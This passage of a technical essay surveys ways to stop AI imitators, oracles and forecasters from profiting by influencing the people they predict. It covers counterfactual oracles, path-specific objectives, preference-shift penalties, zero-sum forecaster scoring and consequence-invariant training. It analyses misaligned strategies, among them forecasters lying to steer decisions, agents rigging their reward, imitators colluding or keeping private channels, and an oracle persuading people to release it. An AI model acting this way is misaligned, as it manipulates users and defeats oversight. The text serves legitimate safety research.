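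The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and it is reliable only if the developer has drawn the right arrows. Carroll and colleagues point out in their survey of manipulation that it is hard to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, or either from the AI system, so it is often unclear which nodes to use.

Everitt and colleagues use the diagram to redesign a system that recommends posts. If the system is rewarded for each click, it may show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. The system then gets no extra reward for changing the user's opinions, because the model's predictions don't change with them. But the model has to predict what the user would click before the system influenced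 them. If its training data come from people who had already read the system's earlier posts, its predictions will reflect the effects of those posts. To avoid this, they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it on its own.

A developer could do the same for an imitator by scoring it against a model of the person. But if the developer kept updating the model with the person's latest behaviour, the imitator could again affect its score by influencing the person.

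### Hiding the proposed action

Christiano proposed a way to use the real person instead of a model. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes his plan to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if they had been involved. The operator only has to take part occasionally. The post *human in the counterfactual loop* explains that this is practical because human time is expensive and people respond slowly.

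Arbital carries a detailed version, in which Hugh, Arthur and Eva play the "meeting halfway" game:

1. Arthur, the AI system, receives information about the current situation and proposes an action.
2. Usually the system just takes the action. Occasionally, either at random or because another program suspects a mistake, it contacts Hugh, the human.
3. Everything pauses before the action happens. Hugh has time to understand the situation but doesn't see Arthur's proposal.
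4. Eva, the judge, studies the situation without seeing the proposal either. Hugh can question her to learn how she is likely to judge.
5. Hugh chooses an action that reflects what he wants Arthur to do and that Eva might mistake for Arthur's.
6. Eva sees both actions and guesses whose is whose. If she is right, she earns 1 and Arthur earns −1. If she is wrong, the payoffs are reversed.

Arthur chooses the proposal that maximizes his expected payoff in the current round, assuming that Hugh will be contacted. Because Hugh neither sees the proposal nor experiences its effects before choosing, the proposal can't affect the choice that Eva compares it with. Arthur also has to commit to a proposal before the system decides whether to contact Hugh, so he can't behave well only in the rounds when Hugh is contacted.

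Christiano thought the idea was less strange than it looked. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he argues that the same analysis applies more or less directly to ordinary supervised learning, in which developers collect and label examples, train a system and release it. With Cursor Tab, for instance, the developer could hide a small random share of the suggestions and compare the hidden ones with what the programmer then typed, instead of counting how many suggestions the programmer accepts.

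### An oracle that earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a similar method for an oracle, a system that only answers questions. They pessimistically assumed that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement, and that the oracle would find that answer.

Their counterfactual oracle usually gets no reward. It produces an answer, the developer shuts it down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. The reward is

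R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it has to predict, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that persuaded its readers to do something would earn nothing, because the oracle never receives a reward when it has readers.

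*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes Christiano's counterfactual oversight as the same idea applied to imitating a human. Both designs compare the output with something it couldn't have affected. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle by drawing the world twice, once with the answer shown and once with it hidden, and connecting the reward only to the copy where the answer is hidden. It finds that this removes the oracle's incentive to influence the actual world.

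Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by having a small neural network predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If investors and customers saw it, they reacted, and the company made 70 per cent of its fixed profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 if they saw a prediction of 6.

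The oracle's error fell to zero when the predictions were hidden but not when they were public, as intended. A prediction of 10.5 for the same company would have remained accurate after publication, but the oracle is rewarded for predicting 6. Similarly, a counterfactual oracle would show the shopper the 60 per cent forecast that matches her old records. Removing the incentive to influence the reader therefore makes the forecast slightly wrong about that reader.

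The oracle learns only from erasures, so if the developer hides one answer in a hundred, it takes about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples. The developer also needs a way to check hidden answers. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, the developer has to make sure that someone tries the treatment even when nobody has read the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers, but the system then relies on that model to predict what would happen if nobody read them.

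### When earlier rounds have already changed the person

Hiding an action prevents it from affecting the choice it is compared with, but earlier actions can still affect that choice. In a study by Yakura and colleagues, participants kept using a chatbot's words to describe new pictures after the chatbot was gone. If an imitator has already changed someone's habits, that person will show the new habits in every later check.

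Suppose a developer checks an imitator in the A/B example at random, on one round in ten. In those rounds, the person chooses without seeing the imitator's choice, and the developer uses the person's choice instead of the imitator's. An imitator that tries to influence the person in the first round loses an expected 0.05, because there is one chance in ten that the developer will check it and score it 0 instead of the usual 0.5. With probability 0.9, the attempt goes ahead and raises the imitator's expected score in every later round by 0.04. The attempt therefore lowers its expected total score if one round follows and raises it if two or more do, just as when the developer scored every round openly. The checks make both the loss and the gain about ten times smaller, so they hardly affect which is larger.

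Christiano's protocol avoids this because Arthur maximizes only the payoff of the current round. The protocol needs that rule as well as the hidden proposal, because hiding the proposal does not prevent influence that carries over to later rounds. The rule can fail in the same ways it does for other myopic learners, for example if the developer keeps whichever imitator has done best over several months.

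Even a perfectly myopic imitator may change the person by accident, and nothing in the protocol would then restore the original standard. If the imitator has left the person picking A 90 per cent of the time, the checks will train it to copy the changed person. Hiding one action at a time doesn't keep the person a good standard, which is a separate requirement from removing the incentive to influence them.

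Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a version of this problem with two oracles. If an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, users might ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer instead. The first oracle would then be predicting a world influenced by the second. They conclude that users must not ask again, because users want the answer that would be right if they had read neither oracle's answer.

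By the same reasoning, a live imitator has to be compared with the person as they would be if none of its earlier outputs had affected them. Hiding outputs at random rarely makes this possible. If a developer hides each output half the time, the first ten will all stay hidden in only one run out of 1,024. The developer would have to hide every output from the person for a whole trial, which amounts to recording the person before turning on the imitator. To compare the imitator with the person at a later date, the developer has to estimate how the person would have changed without its influence.

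### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for rewarding a system for some of its effects and not others. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. In one of their examples, political beliefs, a developer may not want to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage, but can still avoid rewarding it for changing them.

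Their method scores an action a by

U(π, a, Z_ā)

The score is the total reward if the system takes action a and then follows policy π, while the delicate part of the world, Z, develops as it would have after a default action ā. The rest of the world responds to a as usual. In effect, the developer deletes the arrows in the causal diagram from the system's action to Z before adding up the reward.

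In the A/B example, the person's habits are the delicate part. The calculation now uses a person who is still evenly divided, so with ten later rounds, influencing the person and then always picking A totals only 5.0. Copying from the start totals 5.5, so the system no longer gains by influencing the person.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate part would have developed:

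- **A default policy.** Simulate what would have happened if a trusted policy had been in charge. They consider this the most principled choice.
- **A rule for natural change.** Assume that the delicate part follows some known pattern of its own.
- **A fixed state.** Assume that it stays as it is, which is reasonable over short periods.

They illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long way. If the person has already fallen into the river, it takes the short way, because the calculation starts from where the person is now.

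Starting from the present can be useful for an imitator too, since it should be able to follow a person who has changed for their own reasons. But the developer has to use one baseline for all the consequences of an act. Suppose the developer instead scores each round against the person as they are at the start of that round, and trains the imitator to maximize the total score. The act that influences the person would then raise the standard score in every later round from 0.5 to 0.9, restoring the incentive to influence them.

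The researchers also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty, because a service may reasonably earn loyalty by being good. When selecting among networks, they recalculated each network's accuracy as though that network hadn't affected anyone's interests. All three ways of estimating those interests slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, while loyalty changed about as fast as before. None of the three added more than 15 per cent to the training time.

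Users' interests still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the service chose articles at random. The simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, so a service that predicted them well would strengthen their existing tastes even if it gained nothing by doing so. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, but they think it might be reasonable to assume that political beliefs are stable, since they already face influence from many directions.

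Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, had raised a related objection to judging safety by incentives alone. A system may push people in a consistent direction because the acts that earn it the most reward also happen to change them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalized by the content they find most interesting. An imitator that shows its predictions could easily change people in this way. The most accurate suggestion for a writer is the word she would usually choose, and seeing it repeatedly may make her choose it even more often.

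Deciding what counts as delicate is also hard. If the accountant's imitator leaves a template with three headings on her computer, the developer could call this a change to her habits or to her working environment. If the developer protects only her habits, the imitator can still gain by changing the template.

### Learning a standard that the system can't influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn what to aim for while they are already pursuing it. A live imitator is in this position, because the person's behaviour determines which outputs will earn a high score. They call the learning process **uninfluenceable** if

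P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over every possible environment μ

where R is a reward function and h is everything the agent has done and observed. The environment alone determines the right reward function, and the agent's experience only helps it work out which environment it is in.

An imitator can find out which of two types a person belongs to and still meet this condition, because the person's type was settled beforehand. Pushing an evenly divided person towards A violates the condition, because the push affects which outputs will match. The condition therefore excludes changing a person but allows learning about them, so the imitator still has an incentive to probe.

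A weaker condition is that the process be **unriggable**, which means that the agent's actions can't change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues show that this isn't enough. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will be rewarded for a win by white rather than black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

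To make any learning process uninfluenceable, they use a counterfactual. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write in a reward of its own. The agent could instead be told to maximize the reward that would have been written there "if we had not turned you on". It can still write whatever it likes in the envelope, but that tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there. The formula is

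P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h), summed over every possible history h

where π is a default policy chosen by the developer. For an imitator, π might be to show the person nothing.

The researchers tested the idea on a small grid where an agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The agent finds out which career is right by visiting its mother or father, and it loses 0.1 for every move. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give, which the researchers also treated as correct.

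| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Visits the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

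In the first two cases, both agents already know what the parents would say. The ordinary agent visits its mother anyway when her answer will make the money count in full. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, because it can count half the value of the money until it hears an answer. The equivalent for an imitator would be to avoid situations where the person would reveal habits that are hard to copy.

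These results show what can go wrong with a standard that the agent can influence. They don't show that the counterfactual standard is better, because the researchers decided in advance that the mother was right. If the father had been right, the counterfactual agent would have confidently followed the wrong advice. An imitator's developer makes the same choice when deciding which default policy defines the real person.

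### Penalizing departures from natural drift

A developer can also let the system's influence count towards its reward, but penalize the system for making people turn out differently than they would have on their own. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

In their model, u is a list of numbers describing a user's preferences, x describes the item the user chooses, and the product xᵀu measures how much the user gets out of it. They measure how far a recommender has shifted someone by

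D = Σ E[xᵀu − xᵀu_safe], summed over time

Here u is the user's actual preferences and u_safe is a set of preferences that the developer trusts. D is large if the user enjoys their choices now but wouldn't have enjoyed them with the trusted preferences. The researchers used two versions of u_safe. One was the user's starting preferences, and the other was the "natural" preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

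For training, they combined these measures into a single objective:

E[xᵀu + ν₁ xᵀu₀ + ν₂ xᵀu_natural]

where u₀ is the starting preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two trusted standards. They gave all three terms equal weight.

The experiment is unusually close to the case where an imitator makes a person predictable. The researchers designed the simulated users to behave less randomly when they had certain preferences, and recommenders could get more engagement from users with those preferences. A recommender trained over a long horizon drove users' preferences towards one spot, and one trained over a short horizon did so less strongly.

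| Recommender | By actual preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the unpenalized long-horizon system were the most satisfied with their choices, but those choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' starting preferences. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

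In practice, a developer can't see users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated browsing histories. A recommender trained with the penalty, using this model in place of the true simulated users, had a combined score of 15.5 when tested on those users, close to the 16.1 of one trained on them directly. But the model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalized system trained the same way, putting it at 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. The model still ranked the systems correctly, but the error is worrying because it made the system that shifted users' preferences look less harmful than it was.

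A penalty doesn't give the same protection as a path-specific objective. Carroll and colleagues' survey distinguishes penalizing influence from having the system plan with a deliberately inaccurate model in which its outputs don't affect the person. A system with the inaccurate model gains nothing by influencing people in any direction, but a penalized system may gain by preventing change. Carroll and Dragan's team warn that a recommender trained only to stay close to people's starting preferences would actively try to keep those preferences from changing.

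A penalty may also be too weak. Suppose a developer used the same three equal weights in the A/B example, with a person who would have stayed evenly divided. Copying scores 0.5 against each standard, or 1.5 a round. An imitator that influences the person and then always picks A scores nothing in the first round, then 0.9 against the actual person and 0.5 against each of the other two standards, or 1.9 a round. Its total score passes that of copying after four later rounds instead of two. The trusted standards don't penalize it for always picking A, because any imitator would match an evenly divided person half the time. The incentive disappears only when the developer gives the actual person no weight.

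### What it costs to use the uninfluenced person

A developer can hide a single action and see what the person does without it, but can't see how that person would work now if they hadn't used an imitator for the past year. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond one time step, experiments can't generally identify the effects their method needs without further assumptions. A developer can calculate these effects in a simulation, but nobody has a reliable simulation of a particular person.

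The developer could compare her with similar accountants who never used the system. This would give a fair idea of how accountants' habits in general had changed, but an imitator of one person has to match the ways she differs from the others. The estimate could also make her more regular than she would really have been, and the imitator would then score well by being too regular.

The standard also becomes less relevant over time. Suppose working with the imitator leads an accountant to give up a fifth of her remaining old habits each year. After five years, she has only about a third of them left. A score based on the uninfluenced accountant would still reward the imitator for reproducing the habits she gave up, which may no longer suit her work. Her circumstances will have changed too, and the developer would have to guess what they would have been without the imitator. Her firm might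 have hired an assistant or given her different clients.

The uninfluenced person never learns anything from the system, even if the real person wants to. Suppose the imitator's suggestions lead the accountant to adopt a better way of recording travel expenses, with her firm's approval. The score would penalize the imitator for imitating her new method, because without the suggestions she would still be using the old one. An imitator meant to work with people for years would have to keep suggesting habits they had chosen to drop.

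If the accountant could approve changes in her habits and have them added to the standard, the imitator would have a reason to get her approval for changes that made her easier to copy, and it could influence her approval as easily as her filing. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Someone outside the imitator's influence, perhaps a colleague who never sees its output, could approve the changes instead, but that person would then decide which of the accountant's new habits count as her own.

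## Scoring and training rules under which influence earns nothing

Counterfactual scoring depends on an estimate of how the person would have behaved without the imitator. Two other proposals don't need that estimate. One makes imitators compete, so that if the person becomes more predictable, every competitor's score rises equally. The other trains a predictor so that it is never rewarded or penalized for the effects of its predictions. Under both, the system may still influence people, but it should gain nothing by doing so.

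### A forecaster that steers a decision

The case for competition starts from a problem with a single forecaster. Hudson uses a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker chooses between two actions and hopes for a particular outcome. That outcome has a 50 per cent chance under the first action and a 25 per cent chance under the second. The forecaster knows this, predicts the chance under each action, and earns the log score on what happens. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the better forecast.

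| Forecast for first action | Forecast for second action | Action taken | Forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | First | −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | Second | −0.562 |

By understating the first action's prospects, the forecaster moves the decision-maker to the second, whose outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster isn't penalized for the lie, because nobody takes the first action and so nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong. Boeken and colleagues find the same incentive with the Brier score as with the log score. Under the Brier score, the lie raises the forecaster's expected score from −0.25 to about −0.19.

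Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule removes the incentive to influence the decision when there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the developer doesn't have to say which ones are good. The decision-maker could choose at random some of the time, so that any forecast might be tested. But every action, including the terrible ones, would then need some chance of being chosen, and few people would stick to that.

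### Zero-sum scoring

Hudson gets around the impossibility result by using two or more forecasters. Each one's score is

own score − average score of the others

where the scores come from a strictly proper rule, such as the log score. The decision-maker is optimistic, which here means believing the most favourable forecast anyone gives for each action, and then takes the action that looks best.

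The main theorem concerns equilibria, sets of forecasts from which no forecaster can gain by departing alone. It assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action that really is best, and all the forecasters are honest about that action. The proof goes like this:

1. In equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of zero. With two forecasters, this is easy to see, because one that expected to lose could copy the other's forecasts and tie.
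2. Nobody makes an action look better than the best action really is. If someone did, the decision-maker would take an overstated action whatever the others said about it. A rival could then forecast that action honestly and expect a positive score, which contradicts step 1.
3. Nobody understates the best action. If someone did, a rival could forecast it honestly. The decision-maker would take it, and the rival would again expect a positive score.

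In the example, suppose both forecasters claim that the first action has a 20 per cent chance. The decision-maker takes the second action and the forecasters tie at zero. If either one switches to the true 50 per cent, the decision-maker takes the first action and that forecaster wins by an expected 0.223.

Under the theorem, forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions and only a weak reason to be honest about them. Hudson describes a decision rule that makes honesty strictly best for every action by always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree. The rule is too fragile to use because the slightest error by any forecaster would make the choice effectively random.

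A decision-maker may also average the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one. This works with two forecasters, provided the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, all of them could understate how good the best action is, and a single forecaster might be unable to raise the average enough to correct it. Occasionally leaving out one forecaster at random removes this problem.

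Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can do this, so a developer is unlikely to end up with the right incentives by accident.

### The experiments

Hudson tested the rule in the small simulation mentioned earlier, in which a model forecasts the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and the decision-maker chose partly at random.

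When the model received credit for its effect on the decision and faced no competition, it became the most accurate model on the actions the decision-maker took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by steering the decision-maker away from that action.

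Two kinds of zero-sum training prevented this. In one, the model competed against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two different forecasts, which competed. Both improved accuracy on the chosen actions and across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

For a model that had already learned to steer, competing against an identical copy worked only about as well as removing the credit for steering, because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Hudson suspects that competition between different forecasts did better because the decision-maker tried more of the actions. These experiments used a toy environment and a decision-maker that followed a fixed formula, so they show that the rule can work but not how well it would work with people.

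### Two imitators of one person

Suppose a developer trains two imitators of the same person and scores each on its log score minus the other's. If the person takes each action a with probability p(a), and the imitators predict q₁(a) and q₂(a), the first imitator's expected score is

[H(p) + D(p‖q₂)] − [H(p) + D(p‖q₁)] = D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁)

The person's entropy appears in both imitators' losses, so it cancels when the losses are compared. A more predictable person helps both equally, and each imitator can outscore its rival only by having a smaller divergence from the person.

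The same thing happens with exact matching in the A/B example. If one imitator gives up a round to push the person towards A, both imitators can pick A afterwards and match 90 per cent of the time. The one that pushed gains no lead in those later rounds, so it never recovers the half point it lost in the first.

Competition also changes which forecast scores best for the shopper who responds to what she sees. A single imitator that minimizes its squared loss shows her 70 per cent. Suppose she instead sees the average of two imitators' forecasts, and each is scored on how much smaller its squared loss is than the other's. If one forecasts 63.3 per cent and the other 70, she sees 66.7 and reads reviews 64.2 per cent of the time, which is much closer to the first forecast. Neither imitator can improve its score by moving away from 63.3 per cent while the other stays there, so both settle on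 that forecast, which is still accurate after she has seen it.

Hudson's theorem doesn't directly cover these cases because it is about forecasters who can influence only which action a decision-maker takes, and who make a separate forecast for each action. An imitator can influence a person in many other ways, and that person is both the decision-maker and the one being predicted. The gain cancels only if the developer scores both imitators on the same actions by the same person, and both can predict the changed person equally well.

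### Weaker rivals, secrets and collusion

If the rival is less skilled, the gain may not cancel at all. Suppose the rival has stopped learning and always predicts 50/50. An imitator that pushes the person to 90/10 and predicts this correctly outscores the rival by 0.368 nats a round, the same amount it would have gained without competition. Two equally skilled imitators avoid this, which is a reason to make them copies of the same model.

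Even equally skilled imitators may have different information. In the A/B example, an imitator could push the person towards A with a false forecast, which would lower its score by about 1.6 nats. Suppose the rival never sees that forecast. It has the information that the person has moved to 90/10, but initially assigns equal probability to A and B being the favourite. The person's choices soon show which it is, so the first imitator's expected lead over all later rounds totals at most 0.693 nats, less than it lost on the false forecast. But if the rival initially assigned such a change a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the lead would eventually total about 6.9 nats, and the first imitator would gain overall.

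A lasting private channel would be worse. Suppose an imitator privately suggests A or B to the person each round, choosing at random, and the person follows the suggestion 90 per cent of the time. A rival that can't see the suggestions can't learn to predict the person better than 50/50, so the first imitator leads by an average of 0.368 nats per round. Competition gives an imitator a reason to make the person predictable only to itself. The developer could prevent this by letting each imitator see everything the other does, if a complete record exists.

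Hudson leaves the theory of forecasters with unequal information to future work, and cites the experiment with two different forecasts as some reassurance. The experiment is only mildly reassuring for this problem, because its forecasts differed due to random changes to one network, whereas the concern here is an imitator with information its rival can't get.

Two imitators can't both raise their scores by colluding, because the scores always add up to zero. With three, two can collude against the third. If two of them know that the person now picks A 90 per cent of the time while the third still predicts 50/50, each of the two expects to gain 0.184 nats a round and the third can expect to lose 0.368. Hudson considers groups of forecasters who act together, and finds that they can help by correcting a false forecast that no single member could outweigh. But in that analysis everyone knows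 the true probabilities, so no group has private information to exploit.

Cancelling the gain from influence means the person's habits no longer affect the imitators' expected scores, so even a small reward from another source could make influence worthwhile. Suppose the developer adds a tenth of the ordinary log score to the competitive score. Against an equally skilled and informed rival, the false forecast then lowers the imitator's score by 1.8 nats but raises it by 0.037 nats in each later round, producing a net gain by the 49th. Training many pairs of imitators and keeping the pair with the best raw accuracy would create a similar reward, shared by both members of the pair.

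### Forecasts for each thing the person might see

Competition can't help when no forecast is correct. For example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to prevent the rise. Boeken and colleagues solve this with a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each action policymakers might take. In their simplified example, the forecaster predicts many cases without social distancing and few with it. After reading both predictions, policymakers impose distancing, and the second prediction comes true.

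This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. Once we know whether policymakers imposed distancing, also knowing the forecast must not help us predict the number of cases. Boeken and his co-authors call such an outcome forecast-invariant. They prove that forecast-invariance is the weakest assumption that guarantees a correct conditional forecast when a developer knows only which variables affect which others.

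An imitator could make its forecasts conditional on what the person sees. It might forecast that the shopper will read reviews 60 per cent of the time if she sees a forecast of 50 per cent, and 65 per cent of the time if she sees 70. Both statements are true whichever forecast the developer shows her. Boeken and colleagues prove that retraining this kind of imitator produces a correct forecast in one round, as long as every condition has some chance of occurring. That forecast is also stable and optimal when scored by its divergence, so further retraining cannot improve it.

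The conditions must include everything that the forecast can affect. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast of how much she will enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what she would order. The forecaster could steer her to a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy the meal. Describing the options in more detail reduces this influence, and Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a very large set of options with few comparisons. But an imitator that works beside someone all day may affect them through its tone, its timing and thousands of small edits. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

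As the Othman and Sandholm example shows, ordinary proper scoring rules can reward a false conditional forecast even when a correct one exists. One alternative is to score the forecaster by how well things turn out for the decision-maker. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an honest forecaster in that example expects a score of 0.5 and a lying one expects 0.25. A forecaster could still exaggerate how good the better action is without penalty, so the researchers add an accuracy score too small to make the worse action attractive. This method is a poor fit for imitation because the developer has to say what counts as a good outcome, and avoiding that was part of imitation's appeal.

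The other alternative is to score only the divergence, which the developer has to estimate from at least two observations under the same condition. For a yes-or-no choice, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

where f is the forecast, n is the number of observations and p̂ is the share of them that were "yes". Suppose the person chooses twice between A and B, picking each half the time, and the imitator forecasts 50 per cent. If the two choices are the same, the estimate is 0.25, and if they differ, it is −0.25. Each happens half the time, so the average is zero. For a person who picks A 90 per cent of the time and an imitator that forecasts this correctly, the average is zero as well.

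The developer doesn't need an accurate estimate each time, because the incentive depends only on the average. But the two choices have to be independent, and a person who faces the same situation twice may remember the first time. Under both divergence scoring and zero-sum scoring, an imitator that can't correct a bad forecast can still improve its score by shifting the person's behavior toward that forecast.

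### Keeping consequences out of training

These scoring rules allow people's reactions to the system into training, then try to cancel what the system gains by influencing them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping those reactions out of training altogether. It describes part of Scientist AI, a design that aims to predict the world without having any stake in what happens.

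The predictor learns from a fixed set of statements. Most sources go in as records that someone said something, such as "this author claimed X in 2025". Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as plain facts. The predictor estimates how probable any statement is, aiming for the answer that Bayes' rule would give from its starting beliefs and the data. Separate code, which people can inspect, withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

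The central requirement is that training be consequence-invariant, which means that nothing in the training objective, the update rule or the choice between saved versions may favour a predictor because of what its answers cause, or are expected to cause, after release. This is stricter than giving the predictor a short horizon, because it also rules out choosing the version that has done best with real users. The predictor can still learn about consequences. Training should include questions about what would happen if the system released a particular forecast, but the answers must not affect training through the forecast's influence on the world.

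Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, based on swapping possible futures that the predictor's starting beliefs treat as equally likely, while leaving the past unchanged. If training is consequence-invariant, swapping these futures in the predictor's answers at one step only swaps them in the same way at the next, so training can't push the predictor toward one of the swapped futures over the other.

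They illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a move to the right equals the predictor's forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. A predictor could forecast 75 per cent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the number would hover around 10. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it has to treat 10 and −10 as mirror images. It could still hold the number near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

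That exception matters for imitation. Swapping A and B turns a push towards A into a push towards B, but it leaves a predictable person predictable, so it would not expose a training process that rewarded predictability. Other swaps might, and the plain requirement forbids such a reward outright. Bengio and colleagues say that the exact relation between the plain and formal versions still needs study, and that the formal version is hard to check by observing a system's behaviour.

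### What the safety bound proves

An obvious objection is that a capable system trained to predict accurately might learn to influence the world anyway. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an effect doesn't require aiming for it, and that their training never rewards a predictor for its effects. A dangerous predictor could then arise only by accident, and they set a limit on how likely that is:

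probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers after the safety check raises the risk of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most R × C, or one in a million.

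The proof is a few lines of algebra if we assume that C exists. The researchers argue but don't prove that C and R are both small, and nobody can compute either number in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong approvals per user. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, since real errors needn't be independent. The argument is much weaker for changing one person's habits, which may take only a single message.

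The bound doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors affecting one another. It also assumes that a predictor with the ideal Bayesian answers would be safe to release behind the check. A predictor might also have knowledge or goals that don't show in its stated reasoning. Bengio and colleagues require it to express much of its reasoning in statements that people can read, but accept that this only partly solves the problem.

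### What carries over to an imitator

The Scientist AI is designed to avoid imitating people, because Bengio and colleagues worry that a system trained to continue human text will pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Its predictor instead treats what people say as evidence to explain. If someone wrote X, the predictor must consider, as one possible explanation, that they wrote it because X is true.

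Such a predictor could still estimate what a particular person would do, because that is a fact about the world. A developer could build an imitator by using the predictor to estimate the probability of each action the accountant might take, sampling one action from those probabilities, and having another program carry it out. The training requirement would apply to the predictor unchanged. The predictor would have no incentive to make the accountant more predictable, since no version of it would have gained from doing so.

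The requirement would, however, rule out live comparison for training the predictor or choosing between its versions. The developer could use what the accountant does after release only as ordinary data for a later training run. That would still allow the gradual drift that comes from retraining on people whom earlier versions influenced. Recording what she saw before each choice would help, because the next version could then learn how she responds to suggestions separately from what she does without them.

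The safety argument doesn't cover systems that act by themselves, so it doesn't cover the program that acts on the predictions. Like any imitator, that program would also copy whatever influence the accountant normally has on other people.

### When several predictions would each come true

Removing the reward for influence doesn't determine which forecast to release. Bengio and colleagues want a released forecast q to satisfy

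q = the predictor's estimate of the outcome if q is released

For the shopper, only a forecast of 63.3 per cent stays accurate once it is released. No forecast stays accurate for the contrary person from the earlier example, who always defies the forecast. The releasing program then picks the forecast that comes closest to being accurate, which is about 50 per cent and misses by 50 points.

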